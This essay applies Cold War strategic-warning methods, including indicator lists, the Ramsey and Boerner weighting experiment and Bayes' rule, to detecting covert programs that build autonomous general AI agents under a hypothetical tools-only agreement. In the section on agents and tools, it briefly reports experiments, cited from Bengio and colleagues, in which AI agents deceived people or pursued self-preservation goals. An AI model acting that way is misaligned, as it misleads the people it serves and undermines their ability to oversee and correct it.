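# Cold War warning intelligence and indicator lists applied to covert AI agent programs

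## Strategic warning and the problem of covert AI agent programs

Strategic warning is the branch of intelligence that tries to detect another state's hostile moves early enough for a government to act. It became a separate specialty in the United States in the late 1940s, when the Berlin blockade increased fear of another Pearl Harbor. Analysts usually have to infer a state's intentions from signs such as a call-up of reservists, a propaganda broadcast or an agent's unconfirmed report, because they seldom obtain its war plans. These signs usually have a harmless explanation as well as an alarming one.

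Cynthia Grabo describes a typical case, the months before the Cuban missile crisis, in *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), a textbook that draws on her three decades as a warning analyst in Washington. From early 1962, American analysts noticed unusual Soviet behavior. Moscow seemed to expect a settlement over Berlin that year. The analysts who followed the Soviet Union and Berlin worked largely apart from those who followed Latin America, and almost until the discovery of the missiles in October, both groups failed to see that this expectation might be connected to Cuba. In September the Soviet Union announced an extraordinary rise in the combat readiness of its forces. Analysts realized only in retrospect that the timing probably matched the arrival of the first strategic missiles on the island.

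Governments could one day face a similar problem with artificial intelligence. Suppose states agreed to allow AI as a tool but ban autonomous general agents, and one of them began building such agents in secret. The others would have to infer the program's existence from fragmentary evidence, while the violator would have strong reasons to hide it. This case is hypothetical because no such agreement exists, but intelligence services would probably use indicator lists, which have a long record of successes and failures.

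### The vocabulary of warning

Grabo's 1987 monograph *Warning Intelligence* counts any warning as strategic if it reaches leaders early enough for them to take countermeasures. On 15 November 1950, for example, an interagency committee in Washington judged that China was likely to intervene in the Korean War on a large scale. The main Chinese offensive began on 26 November, so there was time to halt the American and allied advance or prepare defenses. Tactical warning is very short-term notice that an attack is under way or about to start. Davis's *A Watchman for All Seasons*, an article for American intelligence officers, gives the example of the DEW line, a chain of Arctic radars that could report an attack only after the enemy had launched it.

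A strategic warning need not include a date. An analyst may conclude that an attack is probable months ahead or only on the eve of it. In *The Warning Renaissance*, a study of how American intelligence officers understand their work, Proctor (2024) found so many conflicting definitions of strategic and tactical warning that he recommends phasing out both labels. His complaint is fair for an agency that tracks many threats at different stages. For a single threat, the labels still separate a warning that gives a cabinet time to decide from one that leaves a commander only time to react.

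An indicator is an action, named in advance, that an adversary would have to take or would probably take while preparing the move that analysts fear. An indication is evidence that the action is occurring. Analysts compile indicators into a list, which guides the collection of information and which they check against incoming reports. One Cold War list had 123 indicators, including active reconnaissance by aircraft, submarines or surface ships. The CIA's *Study in Indications Methodology* explains that a Soviet Tu-95 bomber's flight over the American aircraft carrier Constellation was an indication of such reconnaissance. No war followed the flight, and an indication never proves that the feared move is coming.

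Specialists have disagreed about how strictly to define "indicator." Patton, in *The Monitoring of War Indicators* (1959), reserved the word for major actions that the Soviet Union would have to take before it was ready for hostilities. Grabo also includes steps that an adversary may take but does not have to. An indicator's absence is more informative under the stricter definition. If an army cannot attack without moving ammunition forward, and good coverage finds no ammunition moving, an attack is less likely. The absence of an optional step, such as a propaganda campaign, is much weaker evidence.

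Capability is what an adversary can do, and intention is what its leaders plan to do. In the autumn of 1950, China assembled a large force in Manchuria. American intelligence underestimated its size but accepted that the buildup was substantial, and so recognized a capability. Yet when President Truman and General MacArthur met on Wake Island on 15 October, both already thought China was unlikely to intervene, and this judgment of intention was wrong. Intelligence analysts have long disagreed about how far they may infer intention from capability.

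A miss is a failure to warn of a real threat, and a false alarm is a warning of a threat that does not exist. Both happened in Korea within a year. Intelligence officers warned repeatedly about North Korea in the twelve months before June 1950, and each time the troop activity north of the border proved to be preparation for maneuvers. In June, similar activity preceded an invasion, which caught the intelligence agencies largely by surprise. Davis connects the two failures and says that repeated warnings make the people who receive them less alert.

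An accurate warning can also look like a false alarm if the attacker postpones the attack. During the first winter of the Second World War, a well-placed German informant told the Dutch military attaché in Berlin of Hitler's plans to attack in the west. The informant's reports were accurate at the time, but Hitler kept postponing the attack, often at the last minute, and officials in The Hague stopped believing the warnings. According to Davis, after the final warning the deputy chief of Dutch intelligence telephoned the German military attaché for reassurance, reportedly received it from the attaché's wife, and went home. German troops crossed the frontier a few hours later.

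### How warning differs from daily reporting and long-range estimates

Intelligence services produce current intelligence, which is a daily account of new developments, and estimates, which are longer-range assessments of where events are heading. Patton wrote that the normal processes behind these products could not adequately warn of a surprise attack, so his colleagues built a separate effort.

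Current intelligence focuses too heavily on what is new. Preparations for war often go back months, and Grabo found that a report that first looked unreliable or even ridiculous could become important once an analyst compared it with later ones. New signs may also stop appearing ten days or two weeks before an attack. A daily bulletin with nothing to add can then give readers the impression that the danger is passing when it may be growing. Secrecy also limits what the bulletin can report. In the week between the discovery of the Cuban missiles and President Kennedy's announcement, none of the usual intelligence publications could mention them.

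Davis illustrates the difference with an imaginary country, Great Frusina, that threatens a small neighbor under American protection. Four analysts have access to the same reports. The political analyst reads the threat as a bid for support from dissatisfied groups at home. The economic analyst calculates how long Great Frusina needs to organize its supplies, and the military analyst counts units near the border. The warning analyst considers whether the quarrel might be cover for a surprise attack on the United States, and so looks at submarines outside their normal waters, at heavy bombers, and at whether museums in Great Frusina's capital are crating their art. The neighbor has no weapon that could reach the capital, so crated paintings would suggest that Great Frusina's leaders expected retaliation from someone else.

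Estimates have a different weakness. Much conventional analysis seeks the most likely outcome, but Proctor found that the literature on warning consistently favors possibilities over probabilities. This is because even an unlikely attack can do great damage. Grabo argues that if analysts in early December 1941 had seen even a 10 percent chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor, the Navy would probably have dispersed its fleet. An estimate that Japan would probably not attack there could have been reasonable on the evidence and still have given the Navy no reason to move its ships.

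Writers on warning intelligence disagree about how far analysts should lean toward the alarming reading. Davis describes the warning analyst as an advocate of the worst possible case who must still give a realistic judgment. Grabo rejects the idea that warning means assuming the worst, because a service that always did so would lose its credibility. The Dutch experience favors her caution, since recipients grew tired of even accurate warnings.

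A warning also has to persuade officials. An estimate can inform them without leading to action, but Grabo holds that a warning does not exist until the policymaker has received it and recognized it as a warning. She counts the Chinese intervention in Korea as a great intelligence failure, despite the committee's judgment of 15 November, because nobody acted on that judgment. A Pentagon warning handbook that Proctor cites sets a slightly lower standard, treating a warning as successful if it enables a decision, including a decision to do nothing.

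### Agents, tools and a tools-only rule

In 1987 Grabo listed verifying arms control agreements, and especially warning of Soviet attempts at deception, among the newer tasks of warning intelligence. She thought such tasks were rather specialized and best left largely to experts. Detecting a covert AI program belongs with them, since the feared event is secret construction, which need not involve troop movements.

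An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, with little human direction. An AI tool performs a bounded task at a person's request and leaves the next step to that person. For example, a tool can explain the fault in a computer program, while an agent told to repair it can read the code, change it, run tests and try again after a failure. The same model can serve in either role, because developers can turn a model that answers questions into an agent by adding software that lets it issue commands and returns the results to it. An outside observer who knows only that a model exists therefore cannot tell whether it is being used as a tool or an agent.

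Advocates of restriction worry about AI agents that are general as well as autonomous, unlike a self-driving car, which acts without constant instruction but can only drive. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and his colleagues warn about generalist agents, which could plan and act across almost all the tasks that people perform. They cite experiments in which AI agents deceived people or pursued goals, such as self-preservation, that no operator had specified. As an alternative, they propose Scientist AI, a non-agentic system that would help human researchers and could also serve as a guardrail against agents that others build anyway.

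In the essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023, revised March 2025) proposes that governments close the "gates" to AI that is smarter than humans, autonomous and general-purpose, and ensure that AI remains a human tool. In the conclusion, he calls for hard global limits that would hold general capability to roughly the human level. He expects these limits to leave room for an enormous industry in AI applications and hardware.

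The most detailed text comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits both the computing capacity, or compute, available for training AI and the research that makes training more efficient. It has these main terms:

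- The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.
- Owners must keep any concentration of chips above 16 H100 equivalents in a monitored facility. One H100 equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, and sixteen of those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Governments must stop research that advances general AI toward superintelligence or undermines verification, with exceptions for safe, application-specific work such as self-driving cars.
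- People may continue to use existing AI models.

A tools-only rule would permit AI tools and narrow systems, including narrow systems that act on their own, and would forbid autonomous general agents. The draft treaty instead restricts the training of more capable models, whether or not anyone intends to run them as agents, and leaves current models in use. A developer could violate a tools-only rule without a large training run, by turning a permitted model into a general agent, so chip controls would catch only some violations. Here, a covert agent program means an undeclared effort by a state or organization to build autonomous general agents in violation of such a rule.

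None of these proposals is in force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. In late 2026, companies openly sell AI agents as ordinary products for programming and other work. A tools-only rule would have to end this legal trade, and the engineers who had worked in it would keep their knowledge.

Legitimate uses would also hide illegitimate ones. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach the designers of AI agreements, compares computing clusters with the fermenters of the biotechnology industry. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and a cluster can serve commercial products, permitted research or a military program. Daley also notes that warning comes too late if monitors detect a forbidden training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model. That stage corresponds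 to the bomber already on its way, so strategic warning would have to come while the project was still under construction.

Missing a covert project could leave the other parties facing a rival with a completed system, while a false alarm could push them into ending an agreement that everyone had been keeping. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders might have to weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

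### Who might break the rule

The difficulty of warning depends heavily on who is cheating. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of potential violator. Scher devised these categories for limits on research, but they also fit a tools-only rule.

A secret state project would have skilled security services and perhaps hidden data centers, and other governments might not know that it existed. Scher compares such a project to the Manhattan Project. This case is the closest to the Cold War warning problem, but American analysts knew which armies to watch and roughly where they were, while the location of a state AI project might be unknown. Scher judges AI research harder to detect than past weapons programs, because chips and data centers are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint and the research needs relatively few chips.

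A known company that exceeds its permission presents almost the reverse problem. Scher means established, generally law-abiding developers such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. Inspectors would know where to find the company and could require records, interviews and access. But they would have to establish what its staff were doing inside a building full of lawful AI work, which might use the same models and chips as a violation.

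A small independent group might consist of rogue academics or ideologically motivated researchers with modest resources. Scher expects any progress by such a group to be slow or to come from a new approach to AI. These groups would probably produce few of the large physical signs that a state project might. In this respect they resemble the terrorist groups that Grabo considered possibly the hardest warning problem. Some might still reveal themselves by publishing their results.

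An indicator list that works against one of these violators could be nearly useless against another. Adapting the Cold War method therefore raises two questions. The first is what actions a covert agent program would have to take, or would probably take, that an outsider could observe in time. The second is whether analysts and leaders would misread good evidence about chips, code and researchers for the same reasons they misread good evidence about armies.

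## How Cold War indicator lists were compiled

### From a checklist to 123 indicators

The first indicator lists date from the spring of 1948. After Communists took power in Czechoslovakia that February, British and American analysts looked for signs that the Red Army was about to seize Berlin. British analysts drew up a checklist for judging Soviet intentions in eastern Germany. They passed it to the Americans in the weeks before the Berlin blockade, according to *The Origins of Indications Intelligence*, a chapter in a history of Cold War warning in Canada and its allies. American officials apparently expanded the checklist to 112 indicators and sent it to London. The Joint Intelligence Committee there cut the list to 81 and approved its own paper, "Indications of Russian Preparedness for War."

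In late 1949 the American intelligence agencies were each asked to name two "Check List officers" who would follow the evidence on every indicator and meet regularly. By January 1950 the Army thought this arrangement too weak, and the Watch Committee, a standing interagency body, soon replaced it. State Department officials agreed that lists would make the work more systematic but worried that a set of approved indicators might lead to "a mechanical handling of the watching process."

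The lists grew quickly. The US Air Force's *Indications List* had 373 numbered entries and dates from 1953, according to the NSA's *Friedman Documents*, a catalogue of papers the agency has released. Air Force officers compiled it from existing lists; 290 entries concerned preparations for general war and 83 an atomic air attack on the United States. The merger left repetitions, such as separate entries for air, ground and naval training programs that ended ahead of schedule. Some entries were very broad, such as an unusual increase in budgets, and others were as specific as the movement of large quantities of burn ointment. The last few entries, which included Soviet bombers flying toward the United States, belonged to tactical warning.

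The Air Force list had 144 entries on the armed forces and only 30 on politics. Grabo (1972) explains in *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence*, the classified work on which *Anticipating Surprise* was based, that lists usually had fewer political and civil entries than military ones. The political and civil entries were also vaguer. For example, "Protracted high-level leadership meetings" could describe a government preparing for war or one dealing with unrest at home.

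During the 1950s, analysts and field commands also made special lists for places such as Berlin, Southeast Asia and the Taiwan Strait, mostly for their own use. The early general lists treated the Soviet Union and China as a single bloc. Grabo reports that from the late 1950s the agencies tried to replace these various lists with single lists they had all agreed on, and that they wrote separate ones for the Soviet Union and China after the two countries split.

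By the early 1960s, the National Indications Center, the small staff that served the Watch Committee, had a revised list of 123 indicators. Ramsey and Boerner's *A Study in Indications Methodology* divides it into three sectors, with 28 indicators on intercontinental strike forces, 62 on general military activity and 33 on civilian activity. The Center's list was about a third as long as the Air Force's. A long list gives more exact guidance, since a dozen entries on the steps of mobilization are easier to look for than one entry that reads "mobilization of manpower." But few people can remember hundreds of entries, so the agencies sometimes also issued short lists of the most critical ones.

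### Choosing what to include

Patton, whom the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (1959) introduced as a pioneer of this work, described how his colleagues chose indicators. They tried to answer five questions:

1. What must the Soviet Union and its allies do to prepare for a major war in the near future? The answers supply the candidates for the list.
2. Which of these steps would follow only, or most probably, from a decision to start a war? Patton looked for urgent and costly actions, which suggest that a state has committed itself.
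3. What information will analysts accept as evidence that a step is under way? The answer depends on what their sources can observe.
4. During a crisis, how can analysts distinguish precautions from preparations for a deliberate attack? A government that fears an attack will also alert its forces.
5. What would show that leaders are in the process of making a decision, possibly about war? The Air Force list, for instance, had an entry for more frequent meetings between senior military and civilian leaders.

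The question about commitment matters because a step can be essential to war and still reveal little about intentions. An army needs ammunition whether it plans to attack or expects to be attacked. Patton offers no reliable way to tell the two cases apart. He concedes that in a local dispute, the forces for a limited attack may be fully in place before any political decision to use them. In that case, a list could do little more than help analysts narrow their search for evidence of the decision.

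Analysts might not observe some major steps directly, so compilers also added what Patton calls contributory indicators, smaller actions that would together reveal the larger one. At the National Indications Center, analysts described how probable each action was and how likely they were to detect it. Ramsey and Boerner consider both judgments essential to defining an indicator. An action the Soviet Union would almost certainly take but no source could see needs different treatment from one that is optional and conspicuous.

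### Where the entries came from

Grabo names three sources of knowledge for compiling an indicator list: logic and historical precedent, the adversary's known doctrine, and the adversary's conduct in a recent war or crisis.

The entries that apply to any country come from logic and precedent. An attacker must at least provide its forces with combat supplies, move or alert them, and order the attack. Most governments will also prepare their own population, and perhaps world opinion. If they expect a long war, they may begin shifting their economies to support it before the fighting starts. These entries are safe but general. For example, an intelligence officer in a foreign capital could do little with an instruction to watch for combat supplies.

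Most improvements to the lists came from what analysts learned about the organization, doctrine and practices of potential adversaries. *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* explains, for example, that the more analysts knew about Soviet plans for using airborne troops or protecting civilians in a nuclear war, the more specific they could make the corresponding indicators.

Doctrine helped much less with politics. Armies have tables that list the people and equipment each unit should have, so analysts can measure departures from them. Grabo points out that no such table exists for political behavior. She recalls a cable that General Lucius Clay, the American military governor in Germany, sent to Washington a few weeks before the Berlin blockade. Clay reported "a subtle change in Soviet attitude which I cannot define" and admitted that he had no data to support his impression. The blockade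 confirmed it, but a compiler could hardly have turned it into a useful entry.

Grabo thought that no amount of theory could replace observing what a country had done in a real crisis. The best cases ended in war or the commitment of forces, because if a crisis faded, analysts could never be certain which actions had been preparations for an attack. Recent cases were also better than old ones. The Chinese intervention in Korea remained invaluable to study, but by the 1970s China's forces and procedures had changed. The 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia provided some of the best postwar information on how the Soviet Union mobilized and supplied its troops, and compilers used it to revise their lists.

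Such cases were rare, and each new crisis still produced actions that compilers had not anticipated, some of which might never happen again. New weapons posed a similar problem. In 1959, Patton acknowledged that his colleagues had not produced a satisfactory list for Soviet missiles. They hoped to write one after gaining more experience with American missiles and more information about Soviet operations. The American experience would be a useful guide only to the extent that the Soviet Union prepared its missiles in the same way.

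### Four time stages

Patton's colleagues grouped the indicators by how close to war they expected each action to occur:

- Long-range indicators were actions that built up the particular military capabilities needed for a general war, whether leaders were planning that war or only expecting it.
- Medium-range indicators might accompany a decision to make the country ready for any eventuality. They might also follow a decision for war but come before specific operational plans and orders.
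- Short-range indicators might accompany the alerting or positioning of forces, either for a particular attack or to meet an American attack that Soviet leaders thought possible.
- Immediate indicators might accompany an attack or come just before it. In practice, analysts often combined these with the short-range group.

The stages separated preparations that a state might make without any commitment to war from those that implied a commitment, and they gave analysts a sense of how soon an attack might come.

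By the time Grabo wrote her handbook, most lists had dropped the stages. She considered the theory reasonable, but experience had shown that it could mislead analysts. Some preparations, such as a program to build large numbers of submarines, took so long that their connection with any particular war was doubtful. Actions that normally came just before an attack could happen months early, as when Soviet units deployed to the Czechoslovak border in May 1968 and invaded in August. In 1956, by contrast, the Soviet Union compressed its preparations for suppressing the Hungarian revolt into a few days.

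Other actions fitted more than one stage. An army might build a road near a frontier as a precaution for a distant contingency, or because it intended to use the road as soon as it was finished. Reports could also arrive days or weeks late, so an action that seemed to have just begun might have been under way for some time.

Compilers removed the most remote preparations from the lists and left analysts to judge timing when interpreting the evidence. Grabo's objections are convincing against using stages to predict timing, but weaker against Patton's other purpose, since a compiler can mark which steps imply a commitment to war without predicting when they will occur.

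### A family of lists

Patton planned several lists because a single one could not serve everyone who might notice an indicator. A general list would describe the major expected actions in broad terms. Functional lists would cover particular fields in much greater detail, including long-range aviation, ground forces, diplomacy, clandestine activity, civil defense, military medicine and the weather service.

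Other lists would translate these entries into things a particular source could observe. One covered changes in Soviet broadcasting, and another might cover radar monitoring. American embassy staff in Moscow would have a list of things they might see during an ordinary day. If they found some subway stations closed and fire engines missing from their stations, this might confirm a suspicion that the last stage of civil defense preparations had begun. People traveling legally by rail would have a list of things visible from a train window.

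Target lists would name installations and military units. At some, only a certain kind of activity would matter, while at others any activity would. Patton's examples of the latter were an elite long-range bomber unit and an air transport unit whose only job, analysts suspected, was to carry nuclear weapons to operational commands.

The source and target lists addressed a weakness of the general list, because an embassy clerk cannot observe "civil defense preparations" but can notice a closed station. They required detailed local knowledge. Patton admitted that the complete set would be massive and that lists often became obsolete quickly. He planned a one-page version of each list. More than a decade later, Grabo reported only some attempts at lists for specific cities and areas. She thought they might be useful to officers in the field but that much work remained.

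### Ten entries from the 123-item list

Ramsey and Boerner print 28 of the 123 indicators as a representative sample. Ten of them appear below, each with the reason it could suggest war and an innocent explanation. Ramsey and Boerner explain several entries while describing an experiment in giving them numerical weights; the other explanations are inferences from ordinary military and diplomatic practice. LRA is the Soviet Long Range Aviation, which flew the heavy bombers, and TAF is the Tactical Air Force. "Satellite" leaders governed Moscow's communist allies, and Peiping is Beijing.

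| Sector | Entry | Why it could suggest war | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike forces | "Major deployment of tankers and long-range bombers to forward bases" | Forward bases and refueling aircraft bring more American targets within range. | An exercise, or a precaution against an American attack |
| Strike forces | "Unusually large and realistic maneuvers of LRA units" | The crews may be rehearsing an attack, or the maneuvers may hide a deployment. | Ordinary training |
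| Strike forces | "Expanded submarine barrier operations" | Submarines placed across sea routes increase the ability to fight a general war. | A naval exercise, or a response to Western patrols |
| General military | "Release or delivery to combat units of specially controlled weapons and equipment" | Units receive weapons that commanders normally keep under separate guard. | A handling drill, or a precaution during a crisis |
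| General military | "Widespread appearance of new cryptographic or transmission systems" | New codes protect the orders for a surprise attack. | A routine change, or suspicion that someone has broken the old codes |
| General military | "Tightening of military security, such as new travel restrictions" | Restrictions keep foreigners from seeing troop movements. | A spy scandal, or a secret weapons test |
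| General military | "Major standdown in TAF for maintenance" | Grounding aircraft for repairs can make more of them ready at the same time. | Scheduled overhaul, or a fault in one type of aircraft |
| Civilian | "Consultation by regional Satellite leaders with Moscow and Peiping" | Allies may be coordinating plans for a war. | A routine meeting, or a show of unity to put pressure on the West |
| Civilian | "Sudden shifts, especially in crises, to softer propaganda themes" | A friendlier tone may persuade the United States to relax its guard. | A genuine wish to settle the dispute |
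| Civilian | "Cancellation of scheduled visits by Soviet scientists outside the Bloc or their recall" | The government may want valuable people home before fighting begins. | A diplomatic quarrel, or fear of defections |

Some entries are much more useful than others. Ramsey and Boerner call the submarine operations relatively unambiguous, but accept that new codes have several other explanations and that tighter security is hard to identify. The entry on softer propaganda is harder to use because the same list also includes "increased belligerency" in Soviet statements. An analyst who already expected an attack could therefore find support in a change of tone in either direction. The two entries make sense only if analysts first specify the kind of attack. A government planning a surprise attack might try to sound friendly, while one drifting from a limited war into a larger one would have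 less reason to.

Another difficulty is that a government that wanted surprise might skip or hide the steps that were easiest to detect. The United States was likely to notice forward deployments of bombers, meetings of bloc leaders and canceled scientific visits. Ramsey and Boerner conclude that these actions fit a gradual escalation better than a pre-emptive attack, although they could logically precede either. Their absence would therefore give little reassurance about the kind of attack that most worried the National Indications Center.

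### How people used the lists

The CIA's *Support for IAC Watch Committee* (1958), a one-page memorandum that accompanied a General Indicator List, calls the list the basic document for everyone associated with the warning effort, which it says included all intelligence personnel to some degree. Patton expected the lists to guide the search for information. If analysts learned that one major step had occurred, they would alert collectors in the field to look for the other steps that should accompany it.

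Grabo writes more modestly that even a major crisis, with a great mobilization and an obvious propaganda campaign, may involve only a relatively small fraction of the actions on a comprehensive list. Analysts can expect even the best collection system to observe a still smaller fraction. Some of the most important steps, especially those just before an attack, will probably escape detection or come to light too late. A list with few observed entries was therefore a poor reason to be confident that no attack was coming. Grabo still wanted compilers to include steps that were hard to detect, since an agency might learn of one by luck.

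Some military attachés, the officers who report on foreign forces from embassies, never received the indicator list they were all supposed to carry and use, and the others treated it as one more document to keep in the safe. Headquarters might well ask attachés about a subject the list covered, but it almost never tied a question to a particular entry.

*A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* explains why an attaché who did read the list would probably put it away again. He could never observe many of the things on it, and the entries within his competence were too general to help. He already knew what was abnormal in his area better than any list could tell him. When he did see something important, it seldom fitted a category and needed a fuller explanation. Grabo considers all four reasons valid. As a crisis developed, he needed to know exactly what to look for and where, and to be relieved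 of routine requests.

Analysts at headquarters seldom consulted the list either, since those who had helped write it usually knew without looking whether a report matched an entry. It became more useful when several worrying developments appeared at once, because an analyst could use it to sort actions into those that had occurred, those that had definitely not occurred, and those on which there was too little information. Analysts could then ask the field about the gaps, such as whether the army had requisitioned civilian trucks. Grabo thought this might be needed twice in a decade. In quiet times, the list was of little use except to reassure people that conditions were normal.

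She also warned analysts against setting up a file for every entry, because they would end up with many empty files and a pile of reports that fit none of them. Her example of an entry that needs no file is a report that a front-line company has received tactical maps of enemy territory just across the frontier. An analyst might never see such a report in a career. One who did would recognize its importance without a file, and would probably not have time to file it before war began. For everyday work she preferred a chronology, which recorded every unusual development by the date it happened and so had room for events that no compiler had foreseen.

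Grabo's account rests on personal experience, as she offers no survey of attachés or count of how often analysts opened their lists. But her experience was long, and she believed in the indications method, so she had little reason to understate the lists' usefulness. She insisted that "the mere ticking off of items" had never produced a warning, which is consistent with Patton's complaint in 1959 that a surprising number of people thought warning could be done mechanically.

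Grabo thought the greatest benefit of indicator lists might come from compiling them. Analysts had to examine in detail what an adversary would do before a war. Specialists who knew how an army mobilized or supplied itself had to work with warning analysts, who knew what kinds of signs to look for but often didn't know these details. Beginners learned a great deal, and experienced analysts always learned something new. Grabo concluded that the time spent preparing the lists would probably not have been wasted even if the agencies had done nothing further with them.

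## How analysts weighed indications against rival explanations

### Why counting indications fails

Suppose during a crisis the Soviet Union cancels military leave, alerts its air defenses, restricts travel, holds unusually large maneuvers and sends more reconnaissance flights toward American ships. An analyst could tick five entries on the National Indications Center's list. These actions could be preparations for a surprise attack, but they would also fit a defensive alert, a large exercise or a diplomatic bluff.

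The total is five under every explanation, so it cannot help the analyst choose among them. Counting also gives every entry the same weight, although one reliable report that combat units had received nuclear weapons might matter more than all five.

Experienced analysts compared incoming reports with a mental picture of how each kind of crisis would look. But nobody wrote these pictures down, and Ramsey and Boerner noted that even one analyst's picture might change frequently. In their experiment, they tried to put such comparisons on paper.

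### The Ramsey and Boerner experiment

The experiment appeared in *Studies in Intelligence*, in an issue that the CIA's index dates to the summer of 1963. The National Indications Center had concentrated on a premeditated Soviet surprise attack, and there was no consensus about what else an adversary might do. Ramsey and Boerner proposed seven hypotheses as a rough approximation:

1. Premeditated surprise attack
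2. Pre-emptive attack, meant to forestall an expected American one
3. Escalation from a limited war to a general war
4. Limited war
5. Guerrilla warfare
6. Diplomatic crisis with no military intent
7. Military suppression of an internal conflict

They then selected 28 of the 123 indicators: six on strike forces, 13 on general military activity and nine on civilian activity. Five people familiar with warning work independently judged how each indicator affected the credibility of each of the seven hypotheses, making 196 judgments apiece. They used a scale from +2 (strong evidence in favor) through 0 (no influence) to -2 (strong evidence against).

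The judges agreed closely on many indicators, although some avoided the extreme weights. They agreed little or not at all on other indicators, so Ramsey and Boerner asked them to write down their reasons. Some of the differences were irreconcilable. Others arose because the judges had understood the hypotheses differently, and much of this disagreement disappeared after they settled what the terms meant and assigned new weights.

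The exercise convinced Ramsey and Boerner that "surprise attack" and "limited war" were too vague. They devised a formula that describes a hostile action by its degree of surprise, the area attacked, the attacker, the forces, the weapons, the targets and any accompanying diplomatic or economic measures. Pearl Harbor, for example, becomes a premeditated surprise attack by Japan, after negotiations, on American possessions and bases, using air and naval forces and high explosives against military targets and their supporting facilities. The formula can generate several hundred thousand hypotheses, but they thought fewer than fifty were plausible. They kept the original seven hypotheses for the rest of the experiment.

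### Measuring how far apart two explanations are

Ramsey and Boerner explain their method with an invented case of three indicators and three hypotheses. The numbers are the judges' average weights.

| | H1 | H2 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator 1 | -1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Indicator 2 | -1.5 | -0.5 | 0 |
| Indicator 3 | -0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each column is a hypothesis's profile, which an analyst can treat as a point in space. The distance between two points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their weights. H2 and H3 differ by 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so they are about 0.7 apart. H1 and H2 differ by 1.5, 1 and 2, so they are about 2.7 apart. These three indicators would therefore be much more useful for distinguishing H1 from H2 than H2 from H3.

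An indicator's usefulness depends on which explanations the analyst is trying to tell apart. The third indicator has the same weight, 1.5, under H2 and H3, so it cannot separate them, but it contributes more than either of the other two to the distance between H1 and H2.

For the real analysis, Ramsey and Boerner cut the 28 indicators to eight to save time. The eight were forward deployments of bombers and tankers, submarine barriers, new codes, tighter security, a maintenance standdown in the Tactical Air Force, consultations among communist leaders, softer propaganda and canceled visits by scientists. Limited war and guerrilla war had the most similar profiles. Diplomatic crisis and the suppression of internal conflicts also had somewhat similar profiles. Each of the three hypotheses involving general war had a distinctive profile.

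With eight indicators, each hypothesis is a point in eight dimensions, which can't be drawn directly. Ramsey and Boerner used a statistical technique called canonical variates to produce a flat map. The technique replaces the eight original scales with eight new ones, each a weighted mixture of all the originals, so that a few of the new scales capture most of the differences among the hypotheses. The map loses some information but still shows which hypotheses are close to each other.

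An IBM 709, a large vacuum-tube computer, did the calculation. One new scale accounted for 52 percent of the information in the seven profiles and a second for 24 percent, so a map with these two as its axes kept 76 percent. The map left out a third scale, which accounted for another 16 percent.

The 52 percent axis mostly separated general war from smaller conflicts. Submarine barriers had the largest effect. Raising a hypothesis's average weight for that indicator by one point moved it 0.86 units toward the general-war side. New codes and softer propaganda also moved hypotheses toward that side, while consultations among communist leaders moved them away from it. Premeditated and pre-emptive attack lay on the general-war side. Limited war, guerrilla war and the suppression of internal conflicts clustered on the other side, and escalation was about midway between.

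On the 24 percent axis, escalation and pre-emptive attack were at opposite ends, largely because the actions that pointed to escalation were easy to detect. Premeditated surprise attack fell between them, though Ramsey and Boerner had expected it near pre-emptive attack. They found its position the hardest to explain and suspected that the judges were unsure what part deception would play in such an attack.

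### What was wrong with the experiment

The next issue of the CIA journal printed a letter from a reader, Anthony Quibble, who had compared the article's explanations with its charts. Ramsey and Boerner had written that the standdown in the Tactical Air Force explained the position of the limited-war cluster, since tactical aircraft would probably fight such a war. But the judges had weighted a standdown against all three hypotheses in the cluster, most strongly against limited war. Quibble suggested that the disagreement might be about timing, since fewer aircraft are available during maintenance but more are ready afterward.

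Ramsey and Boerner conceded the mistake and found two more like it. They maintained that their main conclusions held, because the weights still distinguished the hypotheses and the map still showed how they were related. But the errors show that two specialists could look at a map and write plausible military explanations that contradicted the numbers behind it.

Their article had already listed other weaknesses. The judges had weighed general descriptions, such as a "major" deployment, without knowing how many units were moving, where or when. They had to imagine the international situation for themselves. They also considered each indicator alone, although analysts normally interpret actions in combination. Key terms had no standard definitions, and the weights did not reflect how often an action occurred or how likely American intelligence was to detect it.

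Ramsey and Boerner were encouraged that an "objective" statistical analysis had confirmed their intuitions. The confirmation was weak, because the computer had only rearranged the opinions of five people who probably shared many of those intuitions. The experiment found a consistent pattern in the experts' judgments, but nobody checked whether the pattern was correct by comparing the weights with the outcomes of real crises.

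A weight of +2 on this scale meant "strong" support, but no rule stated how much stronger it was than +1, or how far a +2 and two -1s should move an analyst's opinion. The weights also left out how probable each hypothesis was before the evidence was considered. Bayes' rule, from probability theory, deals with both problems.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Thomas Bayes was an eighteenth-century English clergyman whose work on probability gives a procedure for revising an opinion in light of new evidence. CIA analysts began testing this procedure on intelligence problems in 1967, and Zlotnick used poker chips to explain it to their colleagues in *A Theorem for Prediction*.

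A gambler has one of two boxes but does not know which. In one, 60 percent of the chips are red and the rest blue; in the other, 40 percent are red. The odds are even, or 1 to 1. The gambler draws a red chip. The chance of this is 0.6 if the box is mostly red and 0.4 if it is mostly blue, so the draw is one and a half times more probable with the first box. This number, 0.6 divided by 0.4, is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule says to multiply:

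**revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The odds are now 1.5 to 1 that the box is mostly red. A blue chip would have divided them by 1.5. After 20 draws with 12 red chips and 8 blue, the odds are slightly better than 5 to 1.

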